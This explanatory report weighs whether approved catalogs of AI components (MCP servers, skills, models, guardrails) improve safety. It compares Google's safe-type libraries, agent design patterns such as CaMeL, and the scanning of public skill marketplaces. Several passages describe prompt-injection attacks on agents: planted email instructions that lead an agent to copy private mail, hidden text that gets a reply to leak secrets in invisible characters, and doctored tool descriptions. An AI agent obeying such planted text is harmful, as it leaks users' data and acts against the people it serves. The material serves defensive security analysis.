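# Do pre-approved component catalogs make AI systems safer, or just faster to ship?

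## What is a pre-approved component catalog, and what would count as making a system safer?

A pre-approved component catalog is a list of parts that an organisation or platform has approved for building systems, together with the rules for adding and removing them. In AI, these parts include models, software libraries, design templates, the tools through which a model acts on other software, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. Governments and companies now keep such lists. *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026) sets out the rules for Maryland's state government, whose staff may connect AI tools only to servers on an official registry. Microsoft runs an internal catalog for its own developers. Supporters expect catalogs to reduce both accidents and waiting. The shorter wait is much easier to explain, because a team can pick approved parts and launch without anyone having examined how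 those parts behave together.

### What a catalog may hold

FINOS, a foundation through which financial firms share open-source software and standards, has a draft reference design for systems of cooperating AI agents. The design is an architecture template, a ready-made arrangement of parts that a bank can copy. It includes separate registries for agents, models and tool servers, a bundle of built-in trusted tools such as web search, and several layers of filters. Commercial products have similar features. *Discover and Allow Models*, a guide to the catalog product from the software company JFrog, describes a marketplace of thousands of models, a registry of those an administrator has allowed for a given project, and a page headed "Shadow AI" that lists models in use that nobody manages.

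Suppose an office wants an assistant that reads a shared mailbox and files a weekly report on customer complaints. The assistant is an agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools, such as reading files, sending messages or running code. It connects to the mailbox through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Another MCP server connects it to the office's document store.

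Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe what happens next. The application that runs the agent, known as the host, collects from each server the names of its tools, the inputs they need and a plain-language description of each. It sends that list to the model along with the user's request. The model picks a tool, such as one that searches the mailbox for the word "refund", and returns the tool's name and inputs as text. The host runs the tool and passes the result back, and this repeats until the model calls the document server to save the report. Because the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, a reviewer who checks only the server's code misses some of what steers the agent.

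The office might add a skill, a package of written instructions that gives an agent a new ability. Agent Skills describes the format as a folder with one required instruction file and optional scripts and templates. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) records the format's release as an open standard that December. The office's skill could hold its house style for reports and a script that counts complaints by product. The office might also want a guardrail, a separate filter, often a language model, that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. This one would screen incoming mail for prompt injection, instructions that strangers have planted there for the agent to follow.

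That makes five catalog entries: a model, two servers, a skill and a guardrail. Combining them in one system creates a composition, which has no entry of its own.

### What an approval can mean

Approving the mailbox server may involve any of several different checks. The reviewer may have confirmed who published it, or searched public databases of known flaws and found nothing. They may have read or run the code to look for malicious behaviour, which a database search can't replace because newly written malicious code won't be listed. A lawyer may have accepted the licence. Someone may have tested whether the search tool finds the emails it should, or judged the server fit for a stated use, such as reading complaints but not medical correspondence.

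None of these findings implies the others. Bhatt warns Maryland's staff not to assume that servers from a known vendor are fully safe, because known vendors have had incidents too. Fitness for use transfers least well from one system to another because it depends on conditions of use, the stated assumptions about setting, inputs and neighbouring parts under which an approval holds. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, builds such conditions into its rules. Under its *Generative AI* controls, an outside AI service with models hosted abroad can qualify to process one class of sensitive data by being on the agency's whitelist. For data in the plain "confidential" class, the models must run in Singapore, even if the service is whitelisted.

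The FINOS design shows how much the word "approved" can leave unspecified. FINOS's *Approved-model registry and lifecycle* describes a catalog that holds each model's metadata, version, configuration parameters and usage constraints. The usage constraints help establish whether a model is fit for a stated use, and the version number allows users to pin a component, or fix it to one exact version. The models must also meet "organizational, regulatory, and security standards", but the entry names no test for any of them. The entry is listed with ten related threats, including hidden triggers in a model's weights and discriminatory outputs, but registering a model doesn't protect against a hidden trigger unless somebody has looked for one.

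Rules for MCP servers tend to be more concrete. The table groups the checks from three schemes by the kind of approval they support. The FINOS column draws mainly on the basic tier of FINOS's *MCP Server Security Governance*, a longer guide for financial firms.

| What the approval would establish | FINOS | Bhatt (Maryland) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | Vendor assessment for commercial providers | Reputable vendor or verified open-source project; signed packages | Accountable owner for every server |
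| No known flaw | Vulnerability scans, including of dependencies | Search of flaw databases and recent disclosures | Up-to-date dependencies; no passwords or keys in the code |
| No malicious behaviour found | Source code review, for open-source servers | No general test | Probes for prompt injection and for tools with doctored descriptions |
| Acceptable licence | Licence checks | Not among the criteria | Not among the checks |
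| Performs its task | Not among the checks | Not among the criteria | Tests under load and of recovery from errors |
| Suits a stated use | Usage constraints in the registry | Data-classification rules; minimum permissions | Declared actions and data; privacy and responsible-AI reviews |

Reviewers put most of their effort into security and provenance, and almost none into whether a component does its job well. Even Microsoft's load tests show only that a server stays up, not that its answers are right. A team that takes "approved" to mean "works" is assuming something that reviewers did not check.

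Maryland's scheme pays the closest attention of the three to how a component is used, at least in its rules for logging in. It sorts servers by what their tools can do. A remote mailbox server with read-only tools falls in a middle tier if the mail is not confidential. It may then log in with a fixed key under some conditions. The document server creates files, so it belongs in the top tier, where using a fixed key disqualifies a server. If the mailbox server later gains a tool for sending mail, the state's security office must vet the server again before anyone uses that tool. If the office cannot confirm that a server is read-only, it treats the server as able to write.

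### Lists that advise and lists that bind

A catalog can be a recommended list, which developers can ignore. It can also set defaults. For example, a project template might come with the approved mailbox server, which a developer would have to change to use another. Or it can be an allowlist, where software blocks any unlisted item from being installed or run.

The standard official wording for an allowlist is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalog of safeguards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal systems. Its control CM-7(5) requires an organisation to identify the programs authorised to run on a system, apply a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy to everything else, and review the list at an interval it chooses. Under CM-7(4), the organisation instead lists forbidden programs and lets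 the rest run. The August 2025 update did not change the wording of either control, as NIST's list of changed controls does not include CM-7.

Enforcement depends on how the software recognises a listed item. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) advises against relying on a file's name, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a harmless one. It favours combining the publisher's digital signature with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes when the contents do. The software checks only for a match with the list, so it enforces a careless approval as strictly as a thorough one, although the guide describes the technology's purpose as permitting known good activity and blocking all other activity. In JFrog's product, an administrator allows a model by choosing a project and clicking a button,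 so any examination the organisation wants has to happen before the click or come from separate policies that block models.

Existing catalogs range from advisory to strictly enforced, and their owners' descriptions don't always match the level of enforcement. Maryland forbids unlisted servers but relies largely on staff duties and periodic audits. A Microsoft manager says the company uses only vetted MCP servers, but a developer who connects to an unapproved one currently gets what Microsoft calls a "friendly nudge" and a route to registration. Automatic blocking of unknown servers is still a goal there. The draft control in FINOS's *MCP Server Security Governance* is a full allowlist because it requires that agents be unable to reach any server outside the registry. In its longer guidance, FINOS puts this restriction in a central proxy that the agent's software cannot bypass.

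### Two claims about what catalogs do

The argument for catalogs is that a few experts with time to examine components should catch more problems than individual teams would, and every later project benefits from their work. Without a catalog, each team chooses its own components, often against a deadline and without a security specialist, so a large organisation makes much the same rushed judgement many times. FINOS makes this argument to banks when it urges them to stop solving the same problems independently.

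Problems in the open market strengthen the argument for catalogs. Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six public registries and blamed many of the weaknesses they found on the lack of a vetted submission process. In 304 cases, an attacker could take over a server by claiming an account name that its owner had given up. A developer choosing a mailbox server is unlikely to notice that. Catalogs also help after a component has been compromised. NIST points out that a central inventory lets an organisation quickly find where the component is running and who is responsible for it.

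Critics answer that much of the danger comes from how components interact, and that approving the components ends up replacing a review of the whole system. In the complaints assistant, the mail server is supposed to deliver text from strangers and the document server to write files. Each can do exactly what its reviewer approved while a planted instruction in an email leads the agent to copy private correspondence into a folder that outsiders can open. Neither review covered that path, but a team with five approvals may still feel that the system has been reviewed.

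The written frameworks do not endorse replacing system assessment with component approval. NIST requires a senior official to authorise each system before it operates, under a control separate from the one for the software list. FINOS lists system acceptance testing of end-to-end workflows separately from its control for approving servers. Discussing the 2025 update, a NIST official stressed monitoring a component's "relationship to the overall system" as well as the component itself. So the disagreement is mostly about whether teams keep assessing the whole system once its components are approved.

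There is some reason to worry that teams using a catalog do less checking of the assembled system. Microsoft describes a customer support team that selected an approved connector to pull case histories and shipped a first version "before lunch", with no tickets or detours. In the expert's view, that speed comes from careful work already done on the connector. A critic would ask who reviewed what the new system does with the case histories. FINOS's guidance makes the trade-off more explicit. At its starting tier, a person must approve an agent's actions before they happen. The next tier, meant for production systems of moderate risk, keeps the allowlist but replaces human approval with closer monitoring. That may be sensible, but it removes a check on the assembled system and leaves the checks on its parts.

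Both claims could be true of the same catalog. Vetting may remove bad components, while approval may discourage teams from reviewing the whole system. The net effect depends on how much harm comes from bad components, how much comes from combinations of components, and how much whole-system review teams did before the catalog arrived. If they did almost none, the catalog had little review to displace. NIST makes a narrower case for reusing assessments than the expertise argument does, saying only that reuse can save time and resources.

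### Compared with what?

Showing that a catalog makes systems safer requires comparing it with what teams would have done without it. If the office would otherwise have taken an unvetted mailbox server from a public registry, the catalog removes whatever dangers its reviewers can detect. If the office would have written its own server, the safety benefit is less clear. Home-made code is less exposed to a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component they already trust, and it can include only the two or three functions the office needs. But it may also contain beginner's mistakes that no outsider will spot. Microsoft reports that its teams now reuse trusted servers "instead of creating new ones", so for some of them the relevant comparison is with home-made code.

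The office might otherwise have built nothing, and a person would have kept reading the complaints. In that case, even a well-vetted assistant adds new risks, whatever good it also does. If a catalog is strict or slow, people may also connect unlisted parts secretly. JFrog's page for unmanaged models and Maryland's ban on "shadow" servers both imply that some people do.

This means simple comparisons can easily mislead. Systems built from a catalog may have fewer incidents because cautious teams like catalogs, or because approved parts tend to exist for routine jobs. Comparing an organisation before and after it adopts a catalog has a similar weakness if it hired a security team in the same year. It would be far more informative to study a rollout in which some teams got the catalog months before others for reasons unrelated to risk.

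To show that a catalog makes systems safer, evaluators would have to count harms, such as leaked mail, wrong reports or unauthorised actions, or at least defects with a known link to them. Microsoft credits its program with faster reviews, more reuse and fewer shadow servers, but gives no figures. These are signs of an orderly process, and a catalog that mainly removes delay could produce them about as easily as one that prevents harm.

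Even then, risk per system differs from total harm. Risk per system is the harm to expect from one assistant over, say, a year. Total harm is the sum across all assistants in use, so it can rise while risk per system falls if the catalog leads people to build many more assistants. A team choosing parts for a single project can reasonably consider only risk per system, but the organisation that runs the catalog is responsible for total harm.

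## When have approved building blocks measurably reduced defects?

The best-documented case is Google, where teams build web applications on a shared set of approved libraries and frameworks. Its security engineers have published before-and-after figures for injection flaws, in which software executes an outsider's text as if it were part of the program. Prompt injection, the main threat to the complaints assistant, is the same problem in a new setting, so Google's method is relevant to agents as well as websites.

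### How Google turned a flaw into a compile error

Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders with a command in SQL, the language most databases use. The program builds the command by joining fixed text, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer =`, to whatever the visitor typed into a box. If the visitor types `7`, the database returns customer 7's orders. If the visitor types `7 OR 1=1`, the database treats the extra words as part of the command and returns everybody's orders, because 1 always equals 1.

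The weak point is the plain text string, which doesn't record where its characters came from. Once the program has joined the developer's words with the visitor's, later code can't separate them. The standard remedy is to put a placeholder in the command and send the visitor's value separately, so that the database never reads it as an instruction. This works only if developers remember to do it every time. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) adds that the burden extends to other developers. If a function builds a query from its input, everyone who calls that function has to know whether the input is trustworthy, which may depend on code that another team wrote.

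Google's engineers moved this burden from the developer to the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Compilers already keep track of types, which are labels for the kind of value a variable holds. The fix has four parts:

1. Engineers define a new type, `TrustedSqlString`, for text that is safe to use as a database command.
2. Only a few "builder" functions can create a value of this type. They accept text that a developer typed into the source code, and have no way to accept text that arrives while the program is running.
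3. A wrapper around the database's query function accepts only a `TrustedSqlString`. The visitor's value goes in separately, through a placeholder.
4. An automated check stops application code from calling the old, unwrapped function.

If a developer now tries to join the visitor's text to the command, the compiler rejects the program because the query function requires a different type of value. The program never runs, so nobody has to spot the flaw in review.

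The same approach works for cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a website puts a stranger's text into a page and the reader's browser runs it as code that has the reader's access to the site. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern describe six safe types for parts of web pages, such as links, scripts and markup. Some of the builders for these types accept outside text, but they first remove anything a browser might execute. If a developer needs something that no builder allows, a security expert reviews the request and can add the file to a central list of exemptions that the compiler reads.

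### What Google's numbers can support

*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) reports that ten years earlier, Google tended to find tens of XSS flaws a year in each large, complex application such as Gmail. By 2024, the count was in the low single digits across all the applications built on the approved frameworks. Kern's 2025 report gives an average of less than one reported XSS flaw a year in total across hundreds of applications. In the applications that use the hardened database interfaces, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw for more than a decade.

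A drop of that size is hard to dismiss, but the evidence is one company's account of its own program, written by people who helped build it, and neither publication gives year-by-year counts. There was no control group. Wang and colleagues say controlled experiments were too difficult at Google's scale, and that other security measures may have contributed to the company-wide trend. Their main measure is the number of flaws outside researchers report for a bounty, which depends on how hard those researchers look. Some of the remaining XSS risk comes from old code, which Google exempts until somebody rewrites it.

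One heavily developed product had 10 reported flaws of the type studied in the year before it adopted the safe types, 2 during the year of the changeover and 1 in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the reports were independent, at least 10 of the 11 reports from the years before and after would fall in the earlier year only about once in 170 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the drop. But the team was an early adopter and spent about a year cleaning up its code, which may have removed flaws that the new types would not have caught.

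The other finding is that the exempt code's share of the reported flaws grew over roughly two years, even as the amount of exempt code shrank. This is less dramatic than the headline numbers, but it is better evidence. It is the nearest thing to a control group in the Google data, because new and old code faced the same bounty hunters and company-wide defences at the same time. Old code may well be worse for other reasons, but that alone would not make its share of the flaws grow as the amount of it shrank.

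The burden on developers was small. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of Google's million-plus JavaScript files had an exemption. During five months of the early rollout, the security team received fewer than eight exemption requests a week, in a company with tens of thousands of web developers. A strict catalog evidently doesn't have to create a queue of requests, provided the approved parts cover nearly everything developers want to do.

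Other organisations may find this hard to copy. Wang and colleagues list the conditions that kept the effort low, including mandatory code review, a single repository for most of the company's code and a shared build system. The guarantee also depends on programmers being honest. Kern describes how a determined programmer could rebuild untrusted text from approved constants, character by character, and the compiler would accept the result. That risk is tolerable among Google's own staff but not in a public registry of agent tools, where some contributors will be attackers.

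Kern also reports a drop in memory errors after Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. These languages stop a program from using memory that it shouldn't, which is behind many of the worst security holes. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, even though most of the existing code was still in the older languages. Kern says the number of memory errors also fell dramatically, so the smaller share doesn't only reflect a rise in other flaws.

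### Lists of approved programs

There is less evidence for ordinary allowlists, although governments strongly recommend them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, includes program allowlisting, or "application control", among the eight basic security measures it calls the Essential Eight.

Cronin, in *What is the Essential Eight?*, a guide for businesses, credits ASD with finding that the top four of these measures would prevent 85% of targeted intrusions. Even if that figure is right, it covers all four together, so it doesn't show the effect of application control alone. ASD's current descriptions are more modest. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) calls the eight its most effective strategies, and its *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* bases the model on the agency's experience of threat intelligence,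 incident response and penetration testing. Tenable, a security software company, describes ASD's effectiveness ratings in its *Executive Overview* as a relative scale from "Essential" down to "Limited". This ranking by well-informed experts deserves some weight, but it doesn't measure intrusions prevented. ASD designed the eight for internet-connected office networks and warns that other measures may suit other settings better.

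ASD measures adoption of application control in *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). The share of surveyed federal bodies whose application control reached Maturity Level 2, the level the government requires of its core agencies, was 57% in 2022–23, 36% in 2023–24 and 48% in 2024–25.

ASD attributes the fall to a tougher standard that it introduced in November 2023. It changed the standard because attackers were increasingly "living off the land", which means using legitimate programs already on the machine. An allowlist lets this through because every program involved is on the list. ASD therefore required a yearly review of the rules and, at Level 2, the use of a Microsoft block-list of legitimate programs that attackers are known to abuse. Approving programs one at a time had not been enough, and organisations also had to consider what an intruder could do with the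 approved ones.

Simply comparing malware rates between phone apps from reviewed stores and apps from elsewhere would be weak evidence of the effect of review. Malware developers whom a store rejects will publish elsewhere, which raises the malware rate outside the store without making users safer overall. Android by default blocks apps downloaded from arbitrary sites (Kern, 2024, *Secure by Design at Google*), and people who switch off that protection probably differ from those who leave it on. If the store's owner uses the same scanner to review apps and to count malware, the count will also omit anything the scanner misses. A sound comparison would need independent malware detection and similar users in both groups.

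### Approved architectures for agents

An AI model receives its instructions and its data as one stretch of text, much as the database did in the shop example. No compiler can check English for planted commands, and a model may ignore any marker that labels text as data. Some researchers have therefore designed the system around the model to keep instructions and data separate.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each design deliberately limits what the agent can do.

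| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Very little through data that tools return | Requests the designers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Alter the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email | Tasks where the choice of the next step depends on the last result |
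| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged | Tasks that don't split up by document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model returns | Tasks the planner can't lay out without seeing the data |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program first, which then runs on the data | Alter the content of a planned action | Tasks that resist advance planning |
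| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model words its answer | Influence which action the request sets off | The user's own wording when it composes the answer |

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with code written in advance. If the complaints assistant ran on CaMeL and a manager asked for a report on this week's refund complaints, the planning model would receive the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It would write a short program to search the mailbox for "refund", pass the results to the reading model for a summary, and save the summary in the reports folder. An interpreter would then run the program line by line. The reading model would receive the emails but have no tools, and its summary would go into a variable whose contents the planning model would never receive.

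Suppose one of the emails contains the planted instruction from the earlier example, to copy private correspondence where outsiders can read it. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a bad summary. The program has no line that copies correspondence anywhere, and nothing in an email can add one, so the attack fails regardless of which mail server the office has approved.

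The bad summary is still a problem because an attacker could, for example, make the report understate the complaints. In other tasks, corrupted content can also cause an assistant to leak secrets. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant replying to an attacker's email. Hidden text leads it to look up extra sensitive information and encode it in the reply using invisible characters. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't stop this, because sending a reply was part of the plan.

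CaMeL has a second layer for such cases. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those tags against its policies. A policy could block sending anything derived from private mail to a recipient who isn't allowed to read it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the first layer alone, with no policies switched on. It tested five underlying models on a benchmark of tasks for teams of agents, with planted attacks. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it. CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and doesn't automatically carry over when one agent calls another, so an extended version also protects the messages between agents. That version reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. It completed fewer tasks than an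 unprotected system, but the loss shrank as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

With the second layer, the agent completes far fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility, roughly the share of tasks it completes, on a standard set of banking tasks. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that stopping strangers from choosing an agent's actions now reduces utility fairly little, while controlling where data may go can halve it, at least in CaMeL's version.

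Some tasks are impossible under this design, however good the model is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that if the steps of a task are written in untrusted data, the planner can't know what to do without reading that data, which the design forbids. An example is "Do whatever this customer's email asks." Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect few requests to an email assistant to be like this. That seems plausible for the complaints office, but it is their judgement rather than a measurement.

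Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of secrets, which raise doubts about its security guarantee. In one, a variable starts out as "rich" and the program changes it only if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL tags a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the balance is high, that step never runs, so the variable isn't tagged and a later line can reveal that the customer is rich. Garby and colleagues also built an alternative agent whose security properties have a machine-checked proof. With its protections always on, it did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The heavy loss from policy checks may therefore come more from CaMeL's design than from the goal of guaranteeing security.

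The agent designs have a sound mechanism and promising benchmark results, but they don't yet have a record in real use comparable to Google's. Google's results come from products that billions of people use and that outsiders are paid to attack.

### Enforcing a property or vouching for a part

Google's safe types and CaMeL's planner work the same way. In each case, the designers defined one specific error, such as "a stranger's text becomes part of a database command" or "a stranger's text adds a step to the plan". They built a part that makes the error impossible, or nearly so, in every system that uses it properly. The protection applies each time the system is built or run, including in combinations of parts that no reviewer has seen.

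Inspecting a component gives a weaker assurance, because approval then means that somebody looked at it and found nothing wrong. Kern argues in a 2024 paper that expert review and automated scanning usually find some of the bugs in a large codebase but can't be relied on to find most of them. Even a perfect inspection of the mailbox server would not have stopped the planted instruction. A guardrail that screens the mail can't replace enforcement either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that such filters make attacks harder but can't guarantee that all of them will be stopped.

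Program allowlists are strictly enforced, but they rely on inspection. The allowlisting software doesn't control how an approved program behaves or what someone uses it for, so attackers can misuse approved programs, a technique called living off the land. Making a catalog mandatory therefore doesn't give it the kind of protection that Google's developers get from their libraries.

For a catalog owner, this shifts attention from individual components to the framework that combines them. Kern's 2024 paper describes "well-lit paths", which are application frameworks that combine vetted components in vetted configurations, with automated checks to keep them that way. An agent template with a built-in CaMeL-style planner would be a similar catalog entry. If teams had to start from it, the catalog would be approving how components are combined as well as the components themselves.

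This only works for errors that somebody can define exactly enough for software to check. Type systems currently can't check whether a skill's author is honest or whether a search tool finds the right emails, so a catalog still depends on the quality of its inspections to catch those problems.

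## How well do the checks behind AI tool and skill catalogs work?

Public catalogs of agent tools and skills rely mostly on inspection, so their value depends on what inspectors look for and how often they are right. The rules differ widely between catalogs, so a checkmark means different things in different catalogs.

### What the main catalogs check before listing

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project runs the official MCP registry, a public index that other marketplaces copy from. To list a server, publishers must prove that they control a GitHub account or a web domain, and the server's name must match it. This identity check prevents a stranger from listing a server under a well-known company's address. The registry leaves code scanning to the sites that store the code and to the marketplaces that copy the listings, which may add their own checks but don't have to.

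When Model Context Protocol (2025) launched its registry, it asked users to report malicious or fake entries so that maintainers could remove them. The maintainers also remove spam, illegal content and servers that don't work at all. They deliberately leave up servers with security vulnerabilities, and Model Context Protocol advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

Anthropic runs a directory of connectors, its name for MCP servers that work with its Claude models. Its rules forbid tools that both read and write, and tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions or steer Claude towards software the user didn't ask for. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as "Community". Connectors that look especially useful may get a closer review, in which staff test that every tool works. Connectors reviewed this way carry a checkmark and the label "Verified".

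Anthropic now states that verification "isn't a security audit". An earlier version of its *Connector verification* described the same label as a review "for quality and security", so people who learned the label then may still expect more than the company promises. Maryland and FINOS check security and largely ignore whether a server works. Anthropic's closer review mainly checks whether a connector works and gives security less attention. An office that picks a Verified mail connector can expect the search tool to run, but can't assume that anyone has searched thoroughly for ways to abuse it.

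ClawHub, the skill marketplace for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, lets anyone publish but scans what they submit. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes two outside scanners, SkillSpector from the chipmaker NVIDIA and A.I.G from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Their findings go to ClawHub's own reviewer, ClawScan, which mainly checks whether a skill's contents and the access it requests fit its stated purpose. Results range from "Pass" to "Malicious". A Pass means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and the public page omits low-confidence scanner findings.

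Skills.sh, a much larger skill marketplace, had no submission step in early 2026. It listed a skill once someone had installed it with the site's own tool (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, *Malicious Or Not*, 2026).

| Catalog | Publisher's identity | Malicious behaviour | Accidental security flaws | Whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Proof of control over a GitHub account or domain | Left to other sites; maintainers remove what they learn of | Not a reason for removal | Removed only if completely broken |
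| Anthropic, Community | No proof of domain ownership | Automatic scan against the directory's rules | No audit | Developer confirms having tested it |
| Anthropic, Verified | No proof of domain ownership | Automatic scan and closer review | No audit | Staff test every tool |
| ClawHub | Sign-in through GitHub | Two outside scanners and ClawScan | Scanners may flag them | Not among the checks |

The catalogs treat malicious items and vulnerable ones differently. A malicious item is built to do harm, while a vulnerable one contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* invites reports of malicious listings but directs reports of vulnerabilities in a skill to its publisher. Either kind of item could expose the complaints office's mailbox. A "flagged" item is one that triggered a scanner warning, and it may turn out to be neither malicious nor vulnerable.

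### Verified servers have about as many flaws as unverified ones

*Stars Don't Save You*, by the security company TrendAI, tests whether a badge predicts safer code. Between November 2025 and March 2026, TrendAI's researchers collected the details of 9,695 MCP servers from GitHub and three specialised directories. They matched these to the results of an earlier automated audit of the servers' code. People had checked a random sample of that audit's findings.

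The audit found problems in 5,832 servers. For 3,573 of them, the only problem was that callers didn't have to log in, which TrendAI did not think alarming enough to count by itself. The other 2,259 servers, 23% of the total, had 4,982 issues between them.

| Issue | Number | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 2,054 | Anyone who can reach the server can use it |
| Arbitrary file access | 880 | Callers reach files they shouldn't |
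| Denial of service | 490 | Callers can stop the server from responding |
| Command injection | 476 | A caller's text runs as a command on the machine |
| Server-side request forgery | 422 | Callers make the server contact addresses they choose |
| SQL injection | 211 | A caller's text becomes part of a database command |
| Prompt injection | 185 | The server's text gives the agent instructions |
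| Cross-site scripting | 155 | A stranger's text runs as code in a browser |
| Code injection | 101 | The server runs code that a caller supplies |
| Authorisation bypass | 8 | Callers act without the required permission |

TrendAI classifies only the prompt injections as malicious. Most of the rest are mistakes or poor design choices, including 211 cases of the SQL flaw that Google's approved libraries have kept out for a decade.

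Verified servers had nearly as many issues on average as unverified ones. How popular a server was and how much work had gone into it also made little difference. Servers published by companies were not reliably better either. One commercial vendor's seven servers, which connect agents to companies' financial and personnel systems, had 77 issues in total.

This result is believable but weaker than it sounds. TrendAI sells protection against these flaws, and it gives no error rate for its audit. Its comparison counts a bug that crashes a server the same as one that gives an attacker control of the whole machine. It also doesn't adjust for server size. If verified servers tend to be bigger products with more tools, they have more places for flaws to occur, even if their developers are more careful. TrendAI describes no statistical test, so its "no significant difference" is best read as "no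 large difference". The verified group may also be fairly small, because the three specialised directories list at most 1,960 of the servers.

A simpler reason not to expect much from the badges is that only some directories inspect code before awarding them. Others confirm who owns the server or look at how popular it is. Proof of ownership protects users from impostors, which TrendAI did not count, but it does not improve the owner's code.

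### Scanners mostly flag different skills

ClawHub runs several automated checks on every skill and has published the results, so it is a good place to see how far such checks agree. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills at the end of May 2026. VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines. A pattern matcher searches text and code for risky features, such as exposed passwords. SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge whether the skill gives an agent too much power. The researchers all work for either NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, or the foundation that runs ClawHub.

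Of the skills, 52.8% were flagged by at least one of the three scanners, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

The 10.4% overlap between the pattern matcher and SkillSpector is low largely because the pattern matcher flagged 4,434 skills and SkillSpector flagged 32,856. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the pattern matcher did, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern matcher flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. The 6.5% overlap between VirusTotal and the pattern matcher is more striking, because they flagged similar numbers of skills and their overlap could have reached 85%.

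Disagreement doesn't show which scanner is right. If a skill contains no malware but requests far too much access, SkillSpector should flag it and VirusTotal should not, so both can be correct. Two scanners that agree may be making the same mistake. To measure the scanners' accuracy, researchers need an independent verdict on each skill, which this dataset lacks. Its verdicts (61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious) come from a language model that was given the scanners' results, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating these verdicts as the truth.

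ClawHub judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them. SkillSpector had results for only 14 and flagged all 14. Because the other 192 have no SkillSpector result, these counts don't show that SkillSpector is worse at detecting malicious skills.

Agreement between scanners is low outside ClawHub too. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, and all five flagged 33.

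### Why estimates of malicious skills differ so much

According to Holzbauer and colleagues, marketplaces' own scanners flag 6.0% of skills at SkillsDirectory, 23.0% at Skills.sh and 46.8% at ClawHub. These rates differ as much because of the scanners as because of the skills. On Skills.sh, one scanner flagged 3.8% of the skills it examined and another flagged 27.3%.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most flags were false alarms because scanners look at a skill without its context. For example, code that reads passwords is alarming in isolation but normal in a password manager. They randomly sampled skills that two scanners had both rated as risky, and were able to retrieve 2,887 pairs of a skill and its source code repository. A language model then compared each skill with its repository's documentation and code. The repository itself looked suspicious in only 15 cases (0.52%).

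That is good evidence that scanners flag too much, but it doesn't show what share of all skills are malicious. The 0.52% is a share of flagged skills only, and it excludes ClawHub, the site of the best-known attacks, because skills there have no linked repository. A malicious skill in a legitimate-looking repository would also pass. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but a sample that small could include no malicious repositories even if one in ten were malicious.

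Other researchers have tried to count malicious skills directly. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues work for Snyk, which sells security scanners. For *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, they scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026, nearly all from ClawHub. Their scanner raised at least one critical warning on 534 skills. By checking flagged skills by hand, they confirmed that 76 were malicious, about one for every seven with a critical warning. The 76 are a minimum, because nobody checked the skills that the scanner had passed. The scanner's malicious-code detector fired on all 76, but this is weak evidence that it catches most malicious skills, because the team found those 76 by following up the scanner's warnings.

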